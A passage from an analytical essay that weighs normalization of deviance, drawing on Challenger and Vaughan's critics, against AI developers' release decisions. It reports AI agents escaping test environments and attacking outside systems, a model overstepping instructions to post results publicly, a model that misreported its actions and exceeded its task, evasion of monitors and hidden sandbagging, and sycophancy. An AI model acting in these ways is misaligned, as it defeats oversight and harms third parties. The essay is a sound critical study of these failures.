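Outside investigators have so far learned more about the agents than about the staff. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only events between July 7 and 13. METR gives a longer period, although the transcripts it received concentrated on those seven days. Neither period includes the late-May observation. OpenAI was separately reviewing how its own processes had shaped its response.

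OpenAI is also searching for incidents it missed. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *OpenAI cảnh báo đến hơn 100 tổ chức* reports that the search covers about 50 petabytes of data and will probably take months. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of unusual activity by its agents, although a notification does not necessarily mean the agents broke in.

European rules may not require a full account either, since the research prototype was never on the market. According to The Next Web, the EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents only after a model is on the market.

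California subpoenaed OpenAI before suing it. The state's attorney general complains that the company responded with little more than public material and redacted messages to outsiders. The attorney general's office is still waiting for answers to detailed questions about other incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

The lawsuit's one new figure comes from OpenAI, which told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these cases are self-reported and are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

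The dates of those 80 incidents would help show which explanation is right. If staff already knew about dozens of them by June 27, the message board was hardly new, and normalization is much more likely. If OpenAI discovered most of them later, while searching its records, the on-call staff may have been facing something new. The state could use the lawsuit to seek that day's incident log, which might show whether the responders mentioned any earlier escapes and whom they told about this one.

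## AI releases that went ahead despite warnings, and some that did not

OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge the June alert while a test was running, but a company usually has days or weeks to hear objections before a public release. The table compares four releases that went ahead after someone had raised a concern.

| | Bing chatbot, February 2023 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
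|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A user in an earlier trial had complained of abusive replies | Staff thought they had too little time for safety tests | Some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off" | OpenAI found that the model could attack well-protected systems |
| Who had it | Readers of a Microsoft forum, and possibly nobody senior | Safety staff | The testers and whoever approved the launch | OpenAI's leaders and, from August, the public |
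| Who decided | Microsoft | OpenAI | OpenAI, which names nobody | OpenAI, which names nobody |
| What followed | Threatening messages, then limits on use | A disputed finding about persuasion | Withdrawal within days | Release with the strongest cyber functions restricted |
| Source | A public complaint and a former OpenAI employee | Anonymous staff in two newspapers | OpenAI's own review | OpenAI's own announcements |

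### Bing and the first GPT-4o

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot, which ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, to a limited group of users on February 7, 2023. Within ten days the chatbot had threatened some of them and urged Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, to leave his wife. Microsoft then limited each conversation to five turns. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that behavior like this would be impossible to discover in a lab.

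A user had already reported similar behavior in November 2022, complaining on a Microsoft support forum that a Bing chatbot called Sydney had been rude and had replied that reporting it would be useless. Microsoft had been testing Sydney in India since late 2020, at first with older models, so the complaint may have concerned different software. No public evidence shows that it reached anyone planning the launch. If it didn't, the problem was that Microsoft had no good way of getting a warning to its managers, not that they ignored one.

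Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it. The people who ran the trial had bypassed the board, whose members were best placed to connect odd behavior in India with a launch in the United States.

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported in July that OpenAI staff had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

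The Wall Street Journal later put the testing time at nine days. It also reported that an analysis after the release found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. In a system card published in August, OpenAI rated persuasion "medium," the highest level at which its rules then allowed a release. These two accounts are hard to reconcile without seeing the analysis. The anonymous staff may have been right that the testing was rushed, but they objected that nobody could be sure of the model after a week, not that they had found a danger.

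### Why good measurements outweighed the testers

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best documented of the four cases, because *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's own account of the decision. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behavior generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks," thought that it felt slightly off. OpenAI considered holding back the update because of these subjective impressions alone, despite the good test results. It decided to launch, and later called this "the wrong call."

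The measurements outweighed the testers' concerns partly because the testers could not say exactly what was wrong. Some worried about a change in tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy in the hands-on tests. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. Whoever made the decision therefore had only vague concerns to weigh against the favorable measurements.

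The A/B test figures were also less independent of the model's training than they looked. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B test then relied partly on the same kind of rating. A model trained to win approval will probably score well on such a test even if the training has gone too far, so the test was a poor way to detect that problem. The expert testers were the only reviewers using a different standard, and OpenAI gave their view less weight.

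OpenAI's launch procedure added to the imbalance. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch. In March, according to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had criticized the company's stated approach to safety for favoring release unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The testers' doubts fell far short of such evidence, so the decision in April fits his description.

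OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so many people were exposed even in a few days. The company promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block future launches, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good.

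The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the testers' "vibe checks". That is a fair reading, but hindsight makes the testers' judgment look more reliable than it may have been. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it did not say in its review how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. If they felt uneasy every time, their unease in April was little evidence of a problem.

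### GPT-6 Astra

The warning about GPT-6 Astra came from OpenAI's own evaluations. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. In a test based on 20 recent flaws in a browser engine, it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm, and released Astra two days later. At first, only a small group of testers had access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity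 functions.

There is a good case that this was a managed risk. OpenAI's framework had always allowed the release of a Critical model if the safeguards were strong enough. The company delayed parts of the work for several weeks and strengthened its protections. In one set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure 56 percent of the time when its production safeguards were off, while Astra never did. OpenAI also accepted a commercial cost. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards could mistakenly block legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

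The case that a limit had moved rests largely on the same documents. OpenAI went from its first warning to a release in 27 days, and it judged its own safeguards. A refusal rate of 91.5 percent means that about one request in twelve got past the model's own refusals. If an attacker made ten independent attempts at that rate, at least one would succeed about 59 percent of the time. (Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further safeguards behind the refusals, so this is not the chance of a successful attack.)

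The release also depended on monitoring, which had become less reliable. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI notes that the conditions were artificial and that Astra otherwise broke fewer safety rules. But if a model can hide deliberate underperformance when asked to, its good results on other tests are somewhat weaker evidence too. OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests within three weeks of the launch, according to the system card's change log (OpenAI, 2026).

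Going by the wording of its rules, OpenAI did not move any limit in September. Outsiders can't tell whether the company had decided what counted as sufficient safeguards before it saw Astra's results. Its two September announcements give many scores but don't state one at which it would have refused to release Astra. An internal document that gave such a score and was dated before the results would be strong evidence that the company had decided beforehand, while a standard that staff wrote after the tests would be evidence that it had not.

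OpenAI told the public that the danger had grown and then argued that the company could contain it, so Astra is a poor example of people ceasing to notice a danger. *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (lamplighter, 2026), a page on the news site Drudge Retort, quotes a post by Senator Chris Van Hollen, who had asked OpenAI to reconsider the release. In late September he was still waiting for answers to what he called key questions.

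### Delays, restrictions and a cancellation

AI developers have also held models back, and four such decisions became public in 2026.

| | OpenAI's model for long tasks | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Meta's Muse | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | It got around restrictions during internal use | It was unusually good at finding security flaws | Unspecified safety and security concerns | It misreported its actions and exceeded its instructions |
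| Who had it | Staff who used and monitored it | Anthropic | Meta | Safety researchers and leaders |
| Who decided | OpenAI, which names nobody | Anthropic | Meta | OpenAI, which names nobody |
| What followed | A pause, then limited access with new safeguards | Access for selected organizations, then a wider release | A delay | No release, and more training |
| Source | Detailed account by the company | Statements by the chief executive | A remark by the chief executive | A named OpenAI manager, in the press |

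In its pre-deployment tests, OpenAI had not foreseen the failures of its model for long tasks. In one case, staff told the model to post some results only on the company's internal Slack. But the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission, and the model spent an hour finding a way out of its closed environment to make one. Earlier models had given up at that point.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, to check that its new monitoring would catch them. The monitoring caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. The company treated a minor embarrassment as a warning and changed its tests, which is close to what research on near misses recommends. But its care over internal use had not prevented a worse escape during testing. On July 20, the day OpenAI published its account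 of this work, its responders found the credentials that linked its agents to Hugging Face.

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had the same help. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the model had shown that frontier AI poses "very real risks to cybersecurity." *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, reports his claim that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. Outsiders have no way to measure that lead.

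Much less is public about Muse. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed it over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He was arguing that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so the example helped his case. Outsiders cannot tell whether the delay was a serious intervention or an ordinary schedule slip without knowing what Meta found or how long it waited.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest decision of the four. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October for ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes tests in which the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and went beyond its authorized task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite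 meet the bar."

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to give up on hard tasks. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, Anthropic released a rival model on the same day, just before OpenAI's developer conference. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to go ahead and didn't, which makes the decision more credible as restraint. It also kept its 2025 promise to let bad behavior block a launch.

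Other motives may have contributed to the cancellation. OpenAI was facing a Senate hearing that week, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, so a release that went wrong would have been unusually damaging. The cancellation shows that OpenAI could hold back a release under heavy scrutiny, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do under less scrutiny.

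OpenAI also kept the underlying model for further training, so it remained in the company's own systems after the cancellation. Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports Anthropic's general comment to Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe.

### Releases since October

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9 and announced a pause three weeks later. Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes several voluntary steps by the company. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that they include a halt to the general release of new advanced models. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic postponed the launches because safeguards are too weak to prevent misuse.

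Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei said no security incident prompted the training delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). If that is right, Anthropic acted before it had a specific warning, unlike the developers in the other cases.

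The newsletter Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. It concedes that Anthropic's account has some support, because the company had already told investors that it was delaying a training run by more than a month, in the prospectus it filed on October 26 for its stock market listing. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the company probably did delay a run.

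Google, meanwhile, kept releasing models, including four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The site is a weak source, and the count does not show whether anyone at Google had objected to the releases.

Some objections have come before any known harm. Business Today describes an Axios report based on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the report, some employees believe the companies can fix the problems with their unreleased models, while others want the companies to stop training new ones. Because these people spoke before the outcome was known, later events can either support or undercut their views, a fair test that most of the earlier warnings do not offer.

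### The launches nobody hears about

Outsiders learned of the Bing complaint because the chatbot later misbehaved in front of a journalist. They learned of the hurried GPT-4o tests because employees talked to reporters, and of the testers' doubts in 2025 because OpenAI had to explain a failure. An employee's objection to a release is less likely to become public if nothing goes wrong, because she has little to tell a newspaper and her company has no failure to explain.

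This gap makes it impossible to tell how well warnings predict failures. Suppose two developers each make 100 launches, five of which go badly. At both companies, someone had raised a warning before four of the five failures.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Launches with a warning | 20 | 80 |
| Failures among them | 4 (20%) | 4 (5%) |
| Launches without a warning | 80 | 20 |
| Failures among them | 1 (1.25%) | 1 (5%) |

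At Developer A, a launch with a warning is 16 times as likely to fail as one without, so managers who ignore warnings are being reckless. Staff at Developer B object to nearly everything, so a launch with a warning is just as likely to fail as one without. At both companies, four out of five failures followed a warning, so a newspaper reader who hears only about the failures can't tell the two records apart. NASA's managers made a similar mistake when they judged the effect of cold weather by looking only at flights with damaged seals.

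The known cases of restraint have the opposite bias, because companies choose which delays to announce and usually prefer those that make them look responsible. Investors may even reward such an announcement. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei's essay appeared, although Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day for other reasons. A small team that drops a risky feature may never mention it to anyone outside.

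Restraint is also hard to judge afterwards, because a cancellation prevents the event that would have shown whether the warning was right. GPT-6.1 Astra might have caused serious trouble if OpenAI had released it, or it might only have annoyed some customers. Counting four releases and four acts of restraint among the public cases therefore wouldn't show that developers heed warnings half the time.

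### What developers would have to publish

To work out how often developers override warnings, and how often those warnings prove right, outsiders would need a record of every proposed launch. For each one, a developer would have to publish:

- what it proposed to release, including updates it considered minor, models for internal use and launches it later canceled
- every objection that staff or outside testers made before the decision, with its date and seriousness
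- the decision, the role of the person who made it, and any new evidence that answered the objection
- what happened in a fixed period afterwards, such as a year, judged by criteria that the developer had set before the launch

The developer would need to include launches that nobody objected to, for comparison. It would also need a consistent definition of an objection. It is unclear, for example, whether the testers who felt in April 2025 that the model was slightly off wanted to delay it. If the developer asked every reviewer before every launch for a yes or no on releasing the model, nobody would have to infer the reviewers' positions later.

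Anthropic has already published a comparable figure for tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* reports that three organizations were breached in 141,000 runs, or about one for every 47,000. The rate was slightly too low because of the incident Anthropic had missed, but other people could calculate and correct it. None of the developers discussed here publishes an equivalent figure for launches.

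One company's record would provide little evidence in the short term. If a developer overrode objections to 20 launches in a year and none failed, the true failure rate for such launches could still be as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Researchers could combine figures from several developers, but only if those developers used the same definitions. Counting near misses as well as serious failures would also help, because near misses are more common.

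A company would be tempted to leave out awkward objections or discourage staff from making them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz raises the same problem with mandatory risk reports, which a developer could write to satisfy the law without revealing much. An outside auditor could reduce the problem by receiving each reviewer's answer when the company's managers do. The developer could then publish totals and keep technical details confidential, and the auditor could check that no answer had been left out.

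## Objections to normalization of deviance as an explanation

The deviance that preceded the *Challenger* accident may be obvious only in hindsight. When Diane Vaughan began to study the accident, she already knew which of the shuttle's roughly 60,000 parts had caused it. Anyone who reads NASA's records with that knowledge will find a history of O-ring damage leading up to the accident, but the reviewers who approved the flights had to read the same records without it.

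### Hindsight

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) measured how much knowing an outcome changes people's judgment. Students in Israel read 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read only the account. Others also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as true, whether or not it had happened. All of them then used the account to estimate how likely each outcome had been.

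Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. In all 24 comparisons of this kind that Fischhoff made, students who were told an outcome rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also changed which facts they considered important. Students who believed the British had won thought it highly relevant that British officers had learned caution after early defeats, but those who believed the Gurkhas had won did not. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, they still overestimated what they would have known.

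FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three later replications, of which one, with 890 participants, succeeded and two failed. Even the full effect, about 11 points, would only make an existing warning look clearer than it was.

Vaughan thinks the presidential commission made this mistake. Richard Feynman was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on engineering charts for the boosters. The commission had looked only at the boosters' charts, but Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle. A NASA document written before the first flight explained that engineers could never remove every risk, so they had to decide before each launch whether the remaining risks were acceptable, and the phrase showed that they had followed this procedure.

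She makes a similar argument about Roger Boisjoly's 1985 warning of a catastrophe. NASA used "catastrophe" as an official category, and more than 700 parts were in the same category as the boosters, so she thinks the word had lost its force. This argument is less convincing because Boisjoly's memo specified that he meant loss of human life, and he sent it to a vice president at Thiokol, not to a NASA tracking system.

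The hindsight objection also applies to Vaughan, because she traced the history of the part that failed. Her best defense is that the standard she used, which allowed no O-ring erosion, predated the accident. In November 1985, someone with NASA's flight records could have plotted how far reviewers had departed from that standard. But that person would have had no special reason to choose the O-rings over hundreds of other critical parts.

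Vaughan also made a prediction, but it wasn't a very demanding test of her explanation. She ended her 1996 book by warning that NASA was again under the economic strain that had preceded *Challenger*, and *Columbia* broke up seven years later. The shuttle program had about 60 flights left in early 1996, and at a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least one more shuttle was about 45 percent, whatever NASA's culture was like. The board that investigated the *Columbia* accident did find many of the same organizational causes, but it had consulted Vaughan, so its agreement with her isn't independent confirmation.

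### Organizations that accept anomalies and stay safe

NASA accepted anomalies on its safe flights too. In *System Effects*, Vaughan writes that design changes and unpredictable flight conditions led to anomalies on many parts on every mission. An inspector looking for accepted anomalies in 1985 would have found them throughout the shuttle.

Researchers have mostly applied normalization of deviance to organizations that had an accident. Nobody knows how many others accepted anomalies for years and came to no harm, so the concept has no known false-positive rate. Suppose 90 percent of programs that fail had accepted anomalies beforehand, and so had 80 percent of programs that succeed. Finding accepted anomalies would then multiply the odds of failure by only 1.125 (0.90/0.80). If one program in ten fails, 810 of every 1,000 programs would have accepted anomalies, and 90 of those 810, or about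 11 percent, would fail.

| | Programs that fail | Programs that succeed | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted anomalies | 90 | 720 | 11.1% |
| No accepted anomalies | 10 | 180 | 5.3% |
| All programs | 100 | 900 | 10% |

An investigator who found accepted anomalies in a program would raise her estimate of the risk from 10 percent to about 11. She would learn more from finding none, but that would happen in fewer than one in five programs.

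These percentages are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If only 20 percent of successful programs had accepted anomalies, finding them would multiply the odds by 4.5 and raise the risk to 33 percent. Vaughan's remarks suggest that the true share is high, which would make accepted anomalies a poor warning of disaster. She describes the gradual acceptance of anomalies as "part of all change," and thinks it may help explain how social work agencies come to overlook abuse by foster families and how public attitudes to sex have loosened since Victorian times.

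A defender could answer that Vaughan set out to explain one decision, not to forecast others. Her explanation of *Challenger* could be right even if most organizations that accept anomalies are safe, just as oxygen helps explain every house fire but doesn't help predict which houses will burn. If so, accepted anomalies at an AI company may not indicate danger, and a journalist who finds them needs other evidence of it.

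Disasters are easier to study because investigations produce the detailed records that, as Barkett and colleagues put it, "intact organizations withhold." Vaughan has since done fieldwork at four air traffic control facilities, where accidents are rare. More studies like this would supply some of the comparisons that are still missing.

### Culture or power?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and quickly affect one another. He did not think *Challenger* was one of them. In an afterword to the 1999 edition, he argued that managers had used their power over the engineers, and that scholars miss a great deal when they replace power with culture in their explanations. A cultural explanation suits the people at the top because it implies that everyone shared a mistaken belief and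 that nobody imposed it.

Allinson (1998) argues most forcefully, in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, that Vaughan's explanation relieves everyone in the teleconference of responsibility. Vaughan had written that the participants were unlikely to have decided otherwise, given the cultures they belonged to. Allinson also cites her own report that top NASA officials deliberately weakened the agency's internal safety system, which is hard to describe as an innocent mistake. Nor had anyone told the astronauts about the O-ring problem. Even if no rule required managers to pass on the engineers' objections, he thinks they had a duty to do so: "Urgent conditions cry out for rules to be violated."

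Allinson overstates his case in places. He writes that nearly twenty engineers voted unanimously against flying, but some engineers on the call favored the launch.

Two of the Thiokol engineers who took part rejected the idea that everyone had shared the same beliefs. Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, and only Boisjoly disputed her interpretation. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. Allan McDonald, who had refused to sign Thiokol's recommendation to launch, later blamed managers for overriding the engineers and accused NASA of trying to cover it up in his memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings*.

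Vaughan had expected to find misconduct, but when she closely studied the three most controversial rule violations the commission had identified, she found that NASA's rules allowed all three. The commissioners thought "waiving" a launch constraint meant ignoring it, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document granting an exception after an extra review. She also found that the engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had prepared the analyses NASA used to accept earlier damage.

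A manager on the booster project told her in an interview that he had spent far more time on faulty parachutes than on the joints. If a parachute failed, the booster sank and NASA lost an expensive piece of equipment, whereas "we were just eroding O-rings." He thought the erosion had no serious economic consequences, which suggests that managers did not expect it to destroy a shuttle. But he said this six years after the accident, when he had good reason to say he had been unaware of the danger.

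Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds Vaughan mostly persuasive but objects that her argument that nobody acted wrongly often rests on showing that they followed the rules, which "tends to assume what needs to be proven." People can use a procedure as cover for something they know is wrong. He also notes that Vaughan had relatively limited access to events inside Thiokol, where concern about the O-rings may have been greater than it appeared. Robert Ebeling's memo of October 1985 supports this second point. In it, he complained of delays to the work on the seals and began with the word "HELP!"

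For most of the years before 1986, engineers and managers accepted the O-ring damage together, and Vaughan's account of how they came to do so is more convincing than her critics'. The critics are stronger on the night before the launch, when four Thiokol managers knowingly overruled their engineers, who opposed flying. That was an exercise of power, even if the managers sincerely believed that the shuttle would survive. The evidence does not show that they knowingly accepted a high chance of killing the crew.

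Vaughan does hold some people responsible. She traces the schedule pressure to the White House and Congress, which cut the shuttle's budget at the start, and to NASA's leaders, who promised more flights than they could safely deliver. In her view, blaming middle managers excuses these people. But it is difficult to hold anyone to account for a decade of budgets, so Perrow's complaint still has some merit.

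### Breaking rules and following them

Vaughan concluded that "conformity, not deviance" caused the Challenger disaster, because NASA's staff followed rules that led them to accept more and more damage. Popular accounts often reverse this finding by suggesting that people cut corners. Columbia Magazine describes normalization of deviance as the process by which deviations from safety protocols become ingrained in an organization. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, says in its entry on Vaughan's book that people minimized, explained away or dismissed unwelcome test results.

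The warehouse crew that props open a fire door is breaking a rule, so it fits the popular meaning of normalization of deviance better than it fits Vaughan's. In a closer parallel to NASA, the crew would report the open door every month, an engineer would calculate how fast a fire could spread through it, and a manager would sign an exception for another month, with all the paperwork filed. An inspector who arrived unannounced would catch the first crew but find nothing wrong with the second crew's records. To help the second crew, someone would have to ask whether the exceptions made sense.

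It is reasonable to stretch the term somewhat to include rule-breaking, since people can get used to that too, as in many of the cases that Sedlar and colleagues reviewed. But investigators who look only for rule-breaking could wrongly clear an organization like NASA.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the term "normalization of deviance" to AI in a December 2025 essay. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes his argument that companies treat the output of language models as reliable even though the models do not consistently follow instructions. The danger is greatest when an attacker is involved, as in prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page or document that a model will read. More and more companies let models act on such material anyway. Usually nothing goes wrong, so over time the companies relax human checks or drop them.

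Rehberger's argument fits the part of Vaughan's theory about false reassurance. A record without harm may be even weaker evidence of safety for an AI agent than it was for NASA's O-rings, because attackers choose when to strike. An agent may have gone unharmed for a year only because no capable attacker had targeted it yet.

The rest of the theory fits less well. NASA had a written expectation that gas would not damage the O-rings, but many companies that use AI agents never set a standard to drift from. Some know about prompt injection and accept the risk for convenience, which is closer to calculation than to drift. A user who approves an agent's fiftieth request without reading it may just be bored. Rehberger's example would match Vaughan's account if a company required human approval for risky actions, recorded the agent's mistakes, and then formally dropped the requirement because the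 mistakes had done no harm.

### Rival accounts of drift

Other researchers have described organizations that became more dangerous without anyone intending it, and their explanations lead to different expectations.

Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, studied the 1994 incident in which two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. He called the cause practical drift. Each unit had adapted its procedures to its own daily work and assumed that the others still followed the written ones. The differences did no harm until the units suddenly had to coordinate.

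The safety researcher Sidney Dekker used "drift into failure" to describe small adaptations made under pressure from competition and scarce resources, each of which makes the next easier to justify. One of his examples is the Alaska Airlines crash of 2000, which followed the failure of a poorly lubricated part in the tail. Over about a decade, the airline had more than doubled the time between lubrications, in steps that each looked reasonable.

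The sociologist John Downer studies accidents caused by reasonable engineering theories that turn out to be wrong. In 1988, part of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines jet in flight. Engineers had expected any crack in the aircraft's skin to open a small flap that would safely release the pressure, but many tiny cracks joined up instead.

| Account | What an investigator should find before an accident | What would count against it |
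|---|---|---|
| Vaughan: normalization of deviance | Reviewers formally accept a repeated anomaly, and the limit moves | Reviewers stay just as worried but approve anyway |
| Snook: practical drift | Teams depart from written procedures in different ways | Daily practice matches the manual |
| Dekker: drift into failure | Margins shrink in small steps that save time or money | Margins shrink no faster when resources are tight |
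| Downer: reasonable but mistaken knowledge | No warning that experts at the time would have recognized | Anomalies that the accepted theory can't explain |

*Challenger* fits Snook's account poorly because NASA documented its decisions so thoroughly. Downer's account might fit the early flights, but not those after June 1985, when Thiokol found an O-ring with more than twice the erosion its model allowed. Dekker's account is harder to separate from Vaughan's because NASA was short of money and time throughout.

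The accounts also call for different precautions. Joint exercises would reveal practical drift by showing each team how the others actually work, but would do little to correct a mistaken theory that all the teams share. If Downer is right, even a perfectly run organization will have some accidents with a new technology, and an investigator who attributes every accident to normalization of deviance will sometimes blame people for missing a danger that nobody knew about at the time.

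### Testing the claim before an accident

Barkett and colleagues describe normalization as invisible to the people undergoing it. If so, a critic can treat one employee's worry as a sign of danger and her colleague's calm as a sign that he has stopped noticing the danger. No answer from the staff could then count against the theory, and researchers would have to settle several things in advance to avoid this problem.

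The organization would need to write a dated document stating what it does not expect to see and what would make it stop. Every time something unexpected happened, it would record its decision and the reasons. This would prevent anyone from choosing the standard after learning the outcome.

Reviewers would also privately estimate the chance of serious harm before each decision and say how worried they were. They would answer both questions because Dillon and Tinsley found that people can feel safer without lowering their estimate of the odds. If deviance is being normalized, worry, and perhaps the estimates too, should fall as harmless anomalies accumulate, even without a new test or analysis that justifies the change. If worry and the estimates fall only after good technical evidence, the organization is probably learning. If both stay high while approvals continue, the reviewers are taking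 a risk they recognize. Published policy revisions can't show which of these is happening.

People who do not know how a program turned out should judge whether its standards loosened. Researchers could give them records from safe and failed programs, cut off at the same stage and with any mention of the outcome removed. If these judges found as much normalization in the safe programs as in the failed ones, its presence would be little use as a warning.

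Comparing failed programs with successful ones would require many cases if the two groups differ only slightly. If 90 percent of failed programs and 80 percent of successful ones had accepted anomalies, researchers would need roughly 200 of each to detect the difference reliably. No single technology has had that many well-documented disasters. If the figures were 90 and 40 percent, about 15 of each would be enough. Researchers could also compare individual components. Or they could count near misses instead of disasters, but they would then have to show that what predicts a near miss also predicts a disaster.

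Anyone who claims that a particular company is normalizing danger should say what result would prove the claim wrong. For example, a critic could predict that over the next two years, teams that formally accept repeated anomalies will have at least twice as many serious near misses per test as teams that fix them. An outside body would have to count the near misses.

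## Where the shuttle comparison holds and fails for AI

Normalization of deviance may not explain what happens at an AI company, even if it explains the loss of *Challenger*, because AI models differ from space shuttles in ways that affect how people judge their safety. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the concept comes from physical engineering, where investigators can measure a fault and trace its effects. The table shows whether each difference makes AI more or less dangerous than the shuttle comparison suggests.

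| Feature | Shuttle | AI | Effect on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The design allowed no erosion, and inspectors measured it in thousandths of an inch | Few agreed limits | Greater |
| Decision point | One launch | Continuous training, internal use and gradual release | Unclear |
| Response to inspection | A seal does not react to a test | A model may behave differently if it recognizes a test | Greater |
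| Repetition | 24 flights of one basic design | Frequent new models | Unclear |
| Reversibility | Nobody could shut off a booster after ignition | Developers can withdraw a model, but not copied weights or some harms | Smaller for ordinary faults, greater for the worst |
| Who bears the risk | A crew of seven | Mostly people outside the company | Greater |

### Measuring a model and stopping it

Shuttle inspectors could compare a burned O-ring with its design drawing, but the AI industry has no agreed limit on how often a model may try to escape during testing. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, Anthropic disclosed that its model Opus 5.5 tried to escape its closed environment in 1.5 percent of test runs. A team that accepted 1.5 percent this year and 2 percent next year might not break any rule.

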